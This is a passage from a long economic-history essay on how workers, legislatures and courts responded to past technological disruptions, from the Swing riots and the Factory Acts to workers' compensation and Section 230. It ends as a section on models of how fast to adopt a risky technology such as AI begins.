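By 2019 the exposed places had more than made up for the lost factory jobs, but the people who had held those jobs mostly had not recovered. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to have left employment or taken lower-paid work outside manufacturing, and those without a degree or with initially low earnings did worst. Autor and colleagues write that former factory workers "age in place", while young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs filled nearly all the new positions.

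The new jobs were often worse than the old ones. In 2000, 84% of manufacturing workers were in industries that paid better than average for comparable workers, compared with 39% of other workers. Much of the job growth after the shock was in shops, restaurants, schools and medical services, many of which served local families and retirees.

Exposed areas could have more jobs than before and still have a smaller share of adults in work, so job counts alone could overstate their recovery. Imagine a town with 15,000 adults and 10,000 jobs that loses 1,000 factory jobs. Ten years later, employers have created 1,200 jobs, but 1,000 young people and immigrants have joined the adult population and hardly any of the factory workers have left. The town now has 10,200 jobs, but the share of adults with one has fallen from 67% to 64%.

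Migration would have made the two figures match, but *Places versus People* reports that moves both into and out of the affected areas were still lower than usual in 2019. The older telephone operators, by contrast, became more likely to leave.

The China shock was faster than most technological transitions, but it also differed from them in other ways. Imports closed whole factories in places that had few other good employers. The change to dial was even more sudden in each city, but it affected a much smaller share of jobs and left other employers largely untouched. Speed alone also can't explain why some countries fared better than others in the China shock. Autor and colleagues note that job losses were smaller in Germany than in the United States and Britain, and that Germany, unlike the other two, was selling far more to China at the same time.

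### When pace matters

Skill specificity and speed probably matter most in combination. If careers last forty years and workers' ages are evenly spread, as assumed for the weavers, an occupation that stops hiring loses 2.5% of its original workforce to retirement each year. It can halve in twenty years without anyone losing a job. If it halves in five years, only 12.5% of the original workforce will have retired, and another 37.5% will have to find different work.

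A faster decline in an occupation may do little harm to workers whose skills other employers want, but for the rest, the pace determines how many are left without suitable work. Slowing a transition is therefore most valuable for workers with specialised skills who are too young to retire, and it may give more of them a chance to retrain if training places are scarce.

This arithmetic depends on both employers and young people seeing that the occupation has no future, and in hand weaving they did not see it. Telephone operators were in a better position, because so many left each year that the occupation could have shrunk quickly without many dismissals. But AT&T needed a full staff until the day it changed over to dial, and the women who lost most were those over 25, who were most likely to have stayed. The surge in Chinese imports lasted about seven years, and fewer than a fifth of factory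 workers would have reached retirement in that time.

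## How politics responded to machines, electricity and computers

Displaced workers who cannot find new jobs can ask politicians for help, but politicians need a reason to listen. English farm labourers in 1830 had no vote and no union, so they burned haystacks and broke machines. Mill workers had no vote either, but they organised committees and petitions and eventually won a ten-hour day. Over the next 150 years, legislators also responded to electricity companies and computers, sometimes within a few years and sometimes after decades.

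### The Swing riots

Threshing separates grain from its husks. English labourers did it by hand with a flail, mostly in winter when farms had little other work, and it provided up to half their winter income. Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and unreliable, but farmers bought more after 1810 as prices fell. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold.

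Riots broke out in Kent in August 1830 and spread across 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on officials. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines before the end of the year. They signed their threatening letters with the name of a fictional leader, "Captain Swing".

In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) asked whether the machines had caused the riots or were only a target for people angry about other things. Nobody had counted the machines, so they searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to 1830 for advertisements that mentioned one, often in notices of farm sales. They added machines from official farming surveys and mapped the results across 9,674 parishes. There were riots in 26% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 14% of the others.

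That comparison could mislead, because farmers may have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because the heavy local clay was wet and hard to work. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines and about half as many riots as those with only light soil. Before 1830, unrest had been similar in both kinds of parish.

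In the simple comparison, each recorded machine was associated with about 0.4 extra riots. The soil method puts the figure above six, but machines missing from the newspapers could explain why it is so high. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those parishes had ever had one advertised. If the newspapers missed machines at that rate everywhere, each recorded machine stood for about nine real ones, and each real machine caused roughly 0.7 riots.

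A weakness of the soil method is that light-soil parishes grew more wheat, so the poor harvest of 1830 might have hurt their labourers more even without machines. A comparison with earlier years cannot rule this out. There is good evidence that machines contributed to the riots, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Access to other work seems to have helped limit unrest. A machine's effect was about a third as large in the half of parishes nearest a manufacturing centre, where labourers could leave for the towns. The effect was larger where landlords had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. These results are simple correlations, because the soil method does not work well on smaller groups of parishes.

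The government sent troops, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. Some magistrates had advised farmers to give up their machines, but the Home Secretary, Lord Melbourne, told the magistrates to stop. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that fear of more riots helped win support for the Reform Act of 1832. The act gave the vote to more middle-class men, but most farm labourers did not get it until 1884.

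The rioters may have slowed the spread of machines without help from Parliament. In a 2017 working paper with the same title, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed "for decades" in the areas that had riots. The published article's abstract and conclusions omit this finding. The journal prints only short articles, so they may have left it out to save space, but it is best treated as unconfirmed.

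Voth argues in the American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) that governments should use welfare to share the gains from new technology and prevent unrest like the English riots of 1830. But England already had parish relief then, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to tell how much anger at the relief system itself contributed to the riots.

### Factory laws that nobody enforced

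In 1784 the magistrates of Manchester resolved not to let parishes apprentice children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Parliament passed a ten-hour law 63 years later. *A History of Factory Legislation* (1911), by Hutchins and Harrison, covers the period in between.

Parliament's first attempt to regulate factory work, in 1802, limited apprentices in cotton and woollen mills, many of them parish orphans, to twelve hours a day and banned night work. Under the *Factory Act 1802*, local magistrates had to appoint two visitors each year, usually a magistrate and a clergyman, and the usual fine was no more than £5. The visitors were often acquaintances of the owners, according to UK Parliament's *Early factory legislation*. Many counties appointed visitors at first, but Innes writes in *Origins of the Factory Acts* that appointments declined and the visitors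 rarely reported. Most mill owners also stopped registering their mills. Sir Robert Peel, the mill owner who had promoted the act, was one of the few who continued.

Steam engines meant that mills no longer had to be beside rivers, so owners could build in towns and hire local children who lived with their parents. The twelve-hour limit did not apply to those children.

Robert Owen, who ran a large cotton mill in Scotland, drafted a much stronger law in 1815. It would have covered all sizeable textile mills, banned work under the age of ten, limited everyone under eighteen to ten and a half hours a day, and created paid inspectors. The act that Parliament passed in 1819 covered only cotton mills, banned work under nine and allowed twelve hours a day for those under sixteen. It left enforcement to the magistrates, who had already failed at it for sixteen years.

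Outsiders had no right to enter a mill, so only workers could report an offence. An informer could collect half of the fine, which was eventually £5 to £10, but would probably be dismissed and find no other work in the district. Adult spinners also had reason to keep quiet, because they could produce more yarn if their young assistants stayed late. In 70 Lancashire mills, other workers employed about half of the workers under eighteen.

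Parliament fixed some of the faults. In 1825 it barred mill owners from judging cases under the act, and in 1831 it extended the ban to their brothers. But over the same years it cut the time for making a complaint from three months to three weeks.

### What paid inspectors changed

The idea of paid inspectors returned in 1833, this time with support from some manufacturers. Larger owners who already kept shorter hours wanted to stop smaller rivals from undercutting them. Campaigners for a ten-hour day ridiculed the plan because they expected the inspectors to side with the mill owners.

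Parliament conceded in the *Factories Act 1833* that people had evaded earlier laws partly because no officer was specifically responsible for enforcing them. The act created four inspectors, who could enter a mill whenever it was running, question people under oath, make binding rules and try offenders themselves. It covered most textile mills, banned children under nine from working except in silk mills, and phased in a 48-hour weekly limit for children under thirteen.

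Four inspectors had to cover about 4,000 mills, according to UK Parliament's *The 1833 Factory Act*. At one mill every working day, each inspector would have needed more than three years to visit his share.

Inspectors also had trouble finding out children's ages, because England did not register births until 1837. The act relied on a surgeon's certificate that the child looked at least nine. Some certificates came from dentists and cow-doctors. Families sent an older child to the surgeon and gave the certificate to a younger one. A boy in Glasgow collected certificates from one doctor after another and sold them for a shilling or two. The Manchester inspector responded by approving particular surgeons, who kept duplicates of the certificates and compared them with the children in the mills. Melbourne objected at first, but the government later allowed the system, and the other inspectors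 copied it.

The number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after the act, according to the economic historian Clark Nardinelli's figures in *Factory Acts*, a Ruhr University Bochum page. The real fall was probably smaller, because younger children with false certificates could be counted as thirteen.

Penalties were often light. A list of prosecutions at The National Archives includes William Kirk of Burnley, whom magistrates fined £3 for employing two young people without certificates. Another summons against him was withdrawn on payment of costs, "in consideration of the state of trade". Historians disagree about how well such prosecutions worked. In 1984, A. E. Peacock called them successful, and Bartrip's *Success or failure?* (1985) challenged his account.

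The inspectors were at least as useful for the information they gathered. They sent regular reports to the government, so ministers no longer had to depend on mill owners and campaigners. One inspector wrote, in a report reproduced on The Peel Web, that most mills fairly observed the main rules but that he expected little improvement until Parliament fixed the law. Another, Leonard Horner, explained that neighbours could tell from a mill's lights that it was running late, but not whether a particular child had worked more than eight hours. He wanted children to work either before or after dinner, which would be easier to check and would leave half the day for school.

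In 1844 Parliament limited children's factory work to six and a half hours a day, close to what Horner had proposed. The same act limited women to twelve hours and required owners to fence dangerous machinery. After eleven years of inspection, Parliament had a much better idea of which rules inspectors could enforce.

### The campaign for ten hours

The mass campaign for a ten-hour day began in 1830, when Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire land agent, published letters comparing mill children to slaves. Workers formed "Short Time Committees" to hold meetings, send petitions and lobby members of Parliament. In April 1832 more than twelve thousand people attended a meeting in York, many after walking through the night in heavy rain. Adults wanted a legal limit on children's hours partly to shorten their own, because a mill could not easily run without its children.

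Wider voting rights did not immediately help the campaign for a ten-hour working day. Michael Sadler, who had led it in Parliament, lost the election in Leeds after the 1832 reform. In March 1844 the House of Commons voted for a ten-hour limit by a majority of nine, then rejected it by three votes later that month.

The bill passed in 1847, helped by a slump. Owners had argued that the country could not afford to lose the last two hours of work, but trade was now so bad that many mills could not stay open for even ten hours. The committees had also supported any candidate who promised to vote for the bill, whatever his party. The law applied to women and to young people aged thirteen to eighteen, and was expected to limit men's hours too. Some owners exploited its loose definition of the working day, and Parliament had to pass further acts to stop them, according to UK Parliament's *Later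 factory legislation*.

### Electricity companies that wanted regulation

Running two sets of electric wires down a street costs more than running one, so electricity companies tended to become local monopolies. American city councils decided who could lay wires, and companies often bribed them. In 1898 Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company, proposed that states set electricity prices and, in return, protect each company from competition. He preferred this to dealing with city politicians or having cities take over the business.

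Wisconsin and New York gave state commissions power over electricity companies in 1907, and many other states soon did the same. This was early in the transition, when only about 8% of American homes had electricity. But customers may not have gained much. The economists George Stigler and Claire Friedland found in 1962 that state regulation had made little difference to prices. In 1978 Gregg Jarrell found that the states that regulated first had lower prices than the others before regulation, and that prices rose afterwards, so these laws may have come early because the industry wanted them.

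The state commissions also had a gap in their powers. In the 1920s financiers bought up local companies through holding companies, which exist to own shares in other firms. If each company raises half its money from voting shares and half from bonds, and half of the voting shares are enough for control, an investor can control $64 million of power stations with $16 million. If a holding company invests that $16 million, an investor can control the holding company with $4 million. A second holding company above the first reduces the investment needed to $1 million.

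Holding companies charged their local companies high fees for management and engineering, and customers paid these fees through their bills. A state commission could do little about a parent company in another state. In 1927 the Supreme Court also ruled that Rhode Island could not set the price of power sold to a company in Massachusetts. By 1932 eight holding companies controlled nearly three-quarters of the private electricity industry.

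Insull's own pyramid collapsed that year, and many small investors lost their savings. The Federal Trade Commission had been investigating holding companies since 1928, so Congress had plenty of evidence when it debated a law. The companies organized a mass telegram campaign against the bill, but investigators found that many of the telegrams carried the names of people who had never agreed to send one. Congress still passed the Public Utility Holding Company Act in 1935, which let federal regulators break up the groups and gave a federal agency power over interstate electricity prices. Lawsuits delayed the break-ups, and regulators did not finish most of them until around 1950.

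### Computers, privacy and jobs

Legislators began regulating computer records before most offices had a computer. In the late 1960s the West German state of Hesse was building computer centres to combine its records on residents. In 1970 it passed the world's first data-protection law, which covered the state's own files and created an independent commissioner to supervise them. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, after public controversy over the computerised census of 1970. The law required anyone who wanted to keep a computer file on people, including private companies, to get a permit from a new inspection board.

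In the United States, officials proposed a national data centre in 1965, and critics in Congress attacked it as a threat to privacy. Congress passed the Privacy Act in December 1974, a few months after the Watergate scandal forced President Nixon to resign. The act let people see and correct many federal records about themselves and restricted how agencies shared them. It did not cover most private companies, and Congress dropped a Senate plan for a permanent privacy commission. Enforcement generally relied on people to sue when an agency violated their rights, much as the early factory laws had relied on workers for enforcement.

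These laws came early partly because people already knew what governments did with paper files and could imagine the harm. But an early law can go out of date. Sweden's permits were practical when a few large organisations owned computers, but not once small businesses started to buy them. Sweden relaxed the system in the 1980s and replaced the law in 1998.

The response to lost jobs also started early but did not last. Congress set up a retraining programme in 1962, when many Americans feared that automation would cause mass unemployment. Unemployment then fell, and officials redirected much of the training to poor young people. In 1966, a national commission on automation recommended a guaranteed minimum income and public jobs, but Congress largely ignored it.

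By the time personal computers reached most offices, the fear of automation had faded. In 1988 Congress required larger employers to give sixty days' notice of mass layoffs, whatever the cause. In 1962 it had created special help, including extra benefits, for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but it set up no equivalent for those who lost them to machines.

### Robots and the 2016 election

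Workers who lose out to machines can also show their anger by voting. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen tested this in a 2018 study of the 2016 American presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure to industrial robots from its mix of industries, much as the China shock research did for imports. Donald Trump did better in the more exposed areas, even after they accounted for imports and other possible causes.

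By one study's calculation, Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and so the presidency, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election. The effect need not have been large, because Trump won each of those states by less than one percentage point, and almost anything that moved a few votes could have changed the result.

The study compared places, so it cannot show that the people who lost jobs to robots were the ones who changed their votes. Even if they were, politicians could learn little about robots from those votes. Trump had campaigned on trade and immigration, and he promised tariffs, which do not help a worker replaced by a machine. Politicians can learn from an election that people are unhappy without learning why, and they may then correct the wrong thing.

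### How long did each law take?

The delays, like Ogburn's estimate for workmen's compensation, depend heavily on the starting date. The table gives two defensible starting dates for each law and counts the years from each date until the law passed, although some laws took much longer to have an effect.

| Law | Earlier starting date | Later starting date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid factory inspectors, 1833 | 1784, Manchester magistrates object to long hours | 1816, parliamentary inquiry into mill children | 17 or 49 years |
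| Ten-hour day, 1847 | 1784, as above | 1830, Oastler's campaign begins | 17 or 63 years |
| State electricity commissions, 1907 | 1882, Edison's Manhattan power station | 1898, Insull calls for regulation | 9 or 25 years |
| Holding company act, 1935 | 1905, an early large holding company forms | 1928, federal inquiry begins | 7 or 30 years |
| Hesse's data law, 1970 | 1951, early commercial computers | 1969, Hesse plans its computer centres | 1 or 19 years |
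| Sweden's data law, 1973 | 1951, as above | 1970, census dispute | 3 or 22 years |
| US Privacy Act, 1974 | 1951, as above | 1965, national data centre proposed | 9 or 23 years |

Politics looks slower when we count from the earlier dates than from the later ones, and neither set is quite right. In 1882 and 1951 the technology existed but had hardly harmed anyone. Inquiries and campaigns begin only after people have noticed the harm, so counting from them leaves out the time it took people to notice.

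Choosing one rule for when to start counting, before seeing the results, makes the comparison fairer. Counting from the first major official inquiry, the factory inspectors took 17 years, the ten-hour day 31 and the holding company act 7. The Privacy Act took 8, if the congressional hearings of 1966 count as the inquiry. But this rule leaves out harms that no official investigated, and the table leaves out harms that never led to a law. Threshers and typists got no law of their own, so including them would make politics look slower.

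### Speed, votes, organisation or disaster

How quickly a technology spread does not explain these delays well. Computers spread more slowly than electricity among American firms, but privacy laws came quickly. Threshing machines spread over more than forty years, and Parliament never helped the threshers adapt. Later governments had more officials and better statistics, which could explain the shorter delays in the twentieth century. Holding companies, however, are the best evidence that speed matters, because they outgrew the state commissions within about a decade.

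The right to vote explains only part of the pattern. Most mill workers could not vote in 1833 or 1847 but still won new laws, while American typists could vote and got little help. Votes probably helped more when people could threaten to vote as a bloc.

Organisation is a better explanation. Mill workers lived close together and kept their committees going for years, while farm labourers were scattered and their riots soon ended. What the industry wanted also mattered. Large mill owners supported inspectors and Insull asked for state commissions, but most mill owners opposed the ten-hour day, which took much longer. Hesse's law and the American Privacy Act mainly restricted governments, so fewer companies had a reason to fight them.

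Disasters seem to affect when a law passes more than whether anyone proposes it. The holding company act passed three years after Insull's collapse, and the Privacy Act passed a few months after Nixon's resignation, but officials had been studying both problems before those events. The Swing riots were just as hard to ignore, yet nobody in power had a plan to help the threshers, and the government's main response was to punish them.

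## How courts responded to industrial accidents and new products

A worker who lost a hand in a machine could sue even if he had no vote or union, but he needed a lawyer, some evidence and a legal rule that held someone else liable. For most of the nineteenth century, British and American judges applied rules that freed employers from liability in many such cases. Britain replaced this system for its most dangerous industries in 1897, and most American states replaced theirs in the 1910s.

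### From an injury to a rule

A lawsuit can begin only after somebody has suffered harm. The claimant has to find a lawyer, sue within a time limit and prove what caused the injury. Proving the cause is fairly easy for a crushed hand but much harder for a disease that develops slowly. Clarence Borel began insulating pipes with asbestos in 1936. Doctors diagnosed his lung disease in 1969, and he sued that year. His case won on final appeal in 1973, three years after his death.

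Many claimants settle for money and drop the case, so no judge rules on the question. If a judge does rule, the loser can appeal, and usually only an appeal court's decision binds other judges. In the United States, a state's highest court binds only the courts of that state, so judges elsewhere can keep disagreeing for decades.

Other companies change their conduct last, after their lawyers and insurers have worked out what the ruling will cost them. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) describes a Virginia coal company that, between 1916 and 1918, paid all 52 injured workers in cases where its lawyers thought it might be liable, but only 34 of 80 where they thought it was not. A ruling could therefore affect payments to people who never sued.

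Without new legislation, judges can order a company to pay or to stop what it is doing, extend an old rule to a new machine, and drop a rule that earlier judges invented. But they can't set up an insurance fund or send inspectors into factories.

### The butcher's van and the railway switch

In 1835 a butcher's servant named Priestley broke his thigh when his master's overloaded van gave way. A jury awarded him £100, but the Court of Exchequer overturned the award in *Priestley v Fowler* (1837). Lord Abinger worried that if masters had to pay in a case like this, a servant could also sue his master because the chambermaid had given him a damp bed.

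Lawyers later treated *Priestley v. Fowler* as the origin of "common employment", known in America as the fellow-servant rule. Under this rule, an employer did not have to pay when one worker's carelessness injured another. Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, thinks this is a misreading. He says Priestley was trying to establish that masters owed their servants a duty of care, and that the English rule began with *Hutchinson v York*, a railway case of 1850. If he is right, the rule is harder to excuse as a relic of small shops and households.

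The leading American case also came from a railway. On 30 October 1837 a switchman left a switch in the wrong position near Newton, Massachusetts. The train ran off the track, and a wheel crushed the right hand of its driver, Nicholas Farwell. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw ruled in *Nicholas Farwell vs. The Boston and Worcester Rail Road Corporation* (1842) that the company owed him nothing. Farwell earned two dollars a day, more than he had earned as a machinist, and Shaw presumed that the higher wage compensated him for the danger. He also thought workers could best protect themselves by watching one another, reporting carelessness and leaving if the employer ignored them.

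Farwell's lawyers pointed out that a man driving a train could hardly watch a switchman further down the line. Shaw replied that courts would find it too hard to decide which workers were close enough to watch each other. He also suggested that Farwell might have had a claim if one company had owned the track and another the trains, which meant that a driver's compensation could depend on how investors had organised the railway.

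Shaw warned against extending his rule too hastily, but judges in nearly every state adopted it. They also excused employers from liability if the worker had knowingly accepted the danger, or if his own carelessness had contributed to the accident. The United States had about 4,000 miles of railway when Farwell lost his case and more than 240,000 by 1910.

Many historians have called these rules a subsidy to young industries. Witt, in *The Transformation of Work and the Law of Workplace Accidents, 1842-1910*, agrees that they saved employers money, but argues that economic needs cannot explain why judges chose these particular rules. He thinks the rules also reflected a belief that skilled workers controlled their own work and should be responsible for their own safety. This view fits Shaw's reasoning well and helps explain why the rules looked worse by 1900, when managers were deciding more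 of the details of the job.

### Britain's acts of 1880 and 1897

According to Stein's *Victorian Tort Liability For Workplace Injuries* (2008), English judges, especially those of the Exchequer, kept interpreting the law in employers' favor. Unions therefore turned to Parliament. In 1876 the member of parliament Alexander Macdonald introduced a union bill to abolish the doctrine of common employment, but it failed.

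The Employers' Liability Act of 1880 let workers sue over defective machinery and supervisors' mistakes. Workers still had to prove negligence, and they still could not claim if an ordinary workmate had caused the accident. In 1882 a court allowed employers to avoid the act by having workers sign away their rights under it.

In 1897, 60 years after Priestley lost his case, Parliament required employers in certain dangerous industries to compensate injured workers whether or not anyone was at fault, except in cases of serious misconduct by the worker. The Factory Acts had required owners to fence dangerous machinery since 1844, so Parliament had acted to prevent these accidents half a century before it arranged for reliable compensation.

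### What injured Americans received

*The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) gives a rough estimate of accident rates based on Oregon records. In a year, about 2 of every 1,000 manufacturing workers died in accidents, 10 suffered a permanent injury such as the loss of a finger or an eye, and 120 had a temporary injury serious enough to qualify for compensation.

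Fishback and Kantor combined several surveys of the families of men killed at work before workers' compensation laws. About 44% of the families received nothing from the employer. The average payment, counting the families that received nothing, was a little over half a year's pay, while the man's lost future wages were worth between ten and twenty years' pay.

Some of these families would have received nothing even if the courts had worked perfectly, because the employer had not been negligent. But people with good claims also gave up. A final decision could take four years, and witnesses often worked for the same employer and feared losing their jobs. In Minnesota, 89% of cases involving a death ended without a court decision.

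Shaw's assumption about wages was partly right. When new laws later raised accident benefits, wages in coal mining fell, which suggests that the old wages had included extra pay for the danger. But miners could not easily use that extra pay to insure themselves. Aetna, a large insurer, set its maximum death benefit for coal miners as low as $250, while a doctor could buy $10,000 of cover.

### Why employers came to support compensation

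The old rules became less reliable for employers after 1900. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*, count 7 states that had limited employers' defences by 1900 and 23 by 1911. State supreme courts decided 154 cases about non-railway workplace accidents in 1900 and 490 in 1911.

In Washington State, judges made the biggest changes themselves. In 1902 the state's supreme court ruled that an employer who had illegally left a machine unguarded could not argue that the worker had accepted the danger. In 1905 it ruled that a law requiring "reasonable" guards required every guard needed to prevent accidents. After that, an accident was itself evidence that the guards were inadequate. The court heard 6 employers' liability cases in 1904, 35 in 1905 and 53 in 1910. Insurance for a new factory with every safety device rose from 45 cents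 to $1.50 per $100 of wages.

Some employers had offered workers guaranteed benefits if they agreed in advance not to sue, but courts generally refused to enforce these agreements, and 28 states banned them by statute. The judges had a good reason, since a man who needed a job might sign away his rights for very little. But their refusal meant that only a legislature could exchange the right to sue for guaranteed payments.

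The American Federation of Labor, the main union organisation, endorsed workers' compensation in 1909. It had spent years trying to weaken employers' legal defences, but too much of the money was going to lawyers and insurers. The National Association of Manufacturers also endorsed compensation in 1911. Compensation would cost employers more on average, but they could predict the cost and often recover it through lower wages. Fishback and Kantor estimate that hourly pay in coal mining fell by about 1.7 cents for every extra cent of expected benefits, enough to cover the employers' insurance. Pay in the unionised building trades did not fall.

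States that had already limited employers' defences were about 8 percentage points more likely to adopt compensation in any given year. States with more dangerous manufacturing did not adopt it sooner. The cost and uncertainty of lawsuits therefore seem to have influenced legislators more than the danger did. Strong unions could have produced both kinds of law. Fishback and Kantor allowed for this, but they could only estimate union strength from each state's mix of industries. Still, the timing and the employers' complaints support their explanation. Judges delayed the correction for decades, then helped bring it about by making the old system expensive.

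### The law New York's judges struck down

In 1910, New York passed a compensation law based on Britain's act of 1897. It covered eight dangerous kinds of work. Earl Ives, a railway worker, filed a claim under it that September, and the state's highest court struck the law down the following March.

In *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway Co* (1911), Judge Werner praised the commission that had proposed the law and conceded that its economic arguments were strong. But he thought that making a blameless employer pay took property without due process of law, which both the state and federal constitutions forbade. He wrote that reformers would have to take their case "to the people and not to the courts".

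The next day, a fire at the Triangle shirt factory in New York City killed 146 workers. New Yorkers amended their constitution in 1913, the legislature passed a new law that December, and payments began in July 1914. The ruling had delayed compensation for injured workers by more than three years. Most other states avoided the constitutional problem by letting employers choose whether to join the compensation system, but took the three old defences away from any who refused.

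Jacob White, a night watchman for the New York Central Railroad, died in an accident two months after payments began. The railroad challenged his widow's award, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law in 1917. The Court pointed out that employers already had to pay for some harm that was not their own fault, such as when a careless employee injured a stranger, and that judges had invented the fellow-servant rule fairly recently. The justices decided that nobody had a right to keep such rules forever, at least if legislators replaced them with something reasonably fair. This was a good answer to Werner, who had treated the link between fault and payment as almost unchangeable.

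### Did compensation make work safer?

Workers' compensation reached far more people than lawsuits had. In Wisconsin, employers' payments for injured workers' wages and medical care rose from about 25 cents per $100 of payroll in 1906 to 82 cents in 1913. In Ohio, only 3% of the families of men killed at work received nothing. Workers also reported many more injuries once they could expect to be paid for them, which gave officials a better idea of how dangerous the work was.

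Compensation laws had mixed effects on safety. One study that Fishback and Kantor describe found that deaths from machinery fell, although a later analysis of the same figures found a smaller drop that could have been due to chance. In coal mining, the laws were associated with a 28% rise in the death rate. Better reporting may explain some of the rise. Fishback and Kantor suggest that miners, who earned more by loading more coal, took more risks once their families had some protection. Mine owners could have hired more supervisors to stop them, but paying compensation was cheaper.

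### A defective Buick wheel

New products raised a different legal problem because the injured person often had no contract with the manufacturer. In July 1911 Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick in New York State when a wooden wheel collapsed, throwing him from the car. He had bought the car from a dealer, and Buick had bought the wheel from another company. Under a rule dating from an 1842 English case about a mail coach, a manufacturer generally owed a duty of care only to its direct customer.

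There were exceptions. In 1852 New York's highest court let a woman sue a manufacturer that had mislabelled a poison, and judges later allowed claims over a scaffold and a coffee urn. In *MacPherson v Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo drew on these cases to rule more broadly that a manufacturer had to make a product carefully if it would probably be dangerous when carelessly made, and if the manufacturer knew that people other than the buyer would use it without further tests. Buick could have found the fault in the car's wheel by inspecting it.

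Judge Cardozo's 1916 ruling in MacPherson v. Buick let people who bought cars through dealers sue the manufacturer for negligence, without new legislation. But between MacPherson's accident and the ruling, the number of cars registered in the United States rose from about 600,000 to 3.4 million. The ruling also applied only in New York. In a similar case about a wheel, a federal appeals court ruled for Cadillac in 1915 and did not reverse itself until 1919. Massachusetts kept the old rule until 1946.

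### Immunity for internet companies

Congress stepped in on the internet before the courts had settled the rules. In 1991 a federal judge in New York ruled that the online service CompuServe was not liable for a defamatory newsletter it knew nothing about. In 1995 a state judge ruled that Prodigy, a rival, could be liable for a user's message, partly because Prodigy removed some offensive posts. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to moderate their services at all. Congress responded with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write.

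Kenneth Zeran's case showed how far this protection went. In April 1995, six days after a bomb killed 168 people in Oklahoma City, somebody advertised T-shirts joking about the attack on the online service AOL. The advertisements gave Zeran's telephone number, although he had nothing to do with them. He received death threats, and at one point an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but new messages kept appearing.

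In *Zeran v AOL* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that Section 230 protected AOL from liability for an anonymous user's messages about Kenneth Zeran, even after Zeran had told the company about them. The judges feared that services would delete whatever people complained about if a complaint could make them liable. This was a reasonable worry, but the ruling left Zeran with no claim against the only company that could have removed the messages.

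Courts across the country followed *Zeran*. About 14% of American adults used the internet in 1995, and companies later built enormous businesses on the assumption that they would not be liable for what users posted. Supporters of Section 230 argue that small websites could not have survived the lawsuits. In 2000 the European Union adopted a less generous rule, under which a service that stores users' material can lose its protection if it leaves illegal material up after learning about it. Online services still grew there, but many of the largest were American companies that had started under Section 230, which makes it harder to compare the two rules.

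Some claimants eventually got around the immunity by suing over a product's design. In 2021 a federal appeals court let parents sue the company behind Snapchat, whose app displayed how fast a user was travelling. The parents argued that this had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously before a fatal crash. Because the claim was about the app's design and not another user's message, Section 230 did not block it. People suing AI companies have since made similar arguments.

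### More test cases or a longer queue?

The individual cases moved fairly quickly compared with most of the laws in the previous section.

| Case | Injury or first harm | Appeal ruling | Time taken | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priestley | 1835 | 1837 | about 2½ years | employer |
| Farwell | October 1837 | 1842 | more than 4 years | employer |
| Ives | September 1910 | March 1911 | about 6 months | employer |
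| White | September 1914 | March 1917 | 2½ years | worker's widow |
| MacPherson | July 1911 | March 1916 | nearly 5 years | car owner |
| Zeran | April 1995 | November 1997 | 2½ years | internet company |

The long delay in compensating injured workers came mainly from early rulings against them. Farwell waited less than five years for a ruling, but he lost, and Massachusetts did not pass a compensation law until 1911, 69 years later.

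When a technology spreads faster, it injures more people early on, so a suitable test case should appear sooner, but the case may take just as long to decide. Suppose a case begins when adoption is at 5% and lasts five years. If the technology takes 40 years to climb from 10% to 90% adoption, the court rules when adoption is about 8%, compared with 45% if the climb takes 8 years.

An early ruling can do harm because the judges have seen little of the technology. Shaw decided Farwell's case before anyone knew how many people the railways would injure, and the *Zeran* judges had never seen a social network with a billion users. Cardozo ruled when cars were already more widespread, and he could also draw on more than sixty years of cases about other dangerous products. The fast spread of a technology is therefore less of a problem for courts when the harm resembles one they already understand.

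The number of lawsuits depends on how clear the law is, as well as on the number of injuries. Cases in Washington's supreme court rose almost sixfold between 1904 and 1905, although its factories had not become six times as dangerous. People were suing because the rules had become uncertain. A clear ruling can reduce the number of pending cases, since both sides then have a better idea of what a fair settlement would be.

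When too few cases settle, the queue can grow quickly. If a court can decide 100 cases a year and 150 arrive, 300 will be waiting after six years, and a new claimant will wait three years. Asbestos caused a severe backlog. It had spread through shipyards and building sites long before Borel won, and about 730,000 Americans had filed claims by 2002. Federal courts sent their asbestos cases to a single judge in 1991 to save time, but were still working through them more than twenty years later.

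## Economic models of how fast to adopt a risky technology

In hindsight, builders and shipyards should have adopted asbestos far more slowly. But people have to choose a speed before they know how dangerous a technology is, and if it turns out to be harmless, going slowly delays its benefits. Since 2023, several economists have built mathematical models of this choice, mostly with AI in mind. Some of the models support delay and others support speed, largely because they are based on different assumptions about how people discover a harm and whether they can undo it.

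Learning by waiting means discovering a technology's harms over time without using it more widely, as when doctors follow a drug's first thousand patients for ten years. Learning by doing means discovering them by using the technology at scale. A side effect that affects one patient in 100,000 will probably not show up among the first thousand, however long the doctors follow them.

### Waiting for bad news

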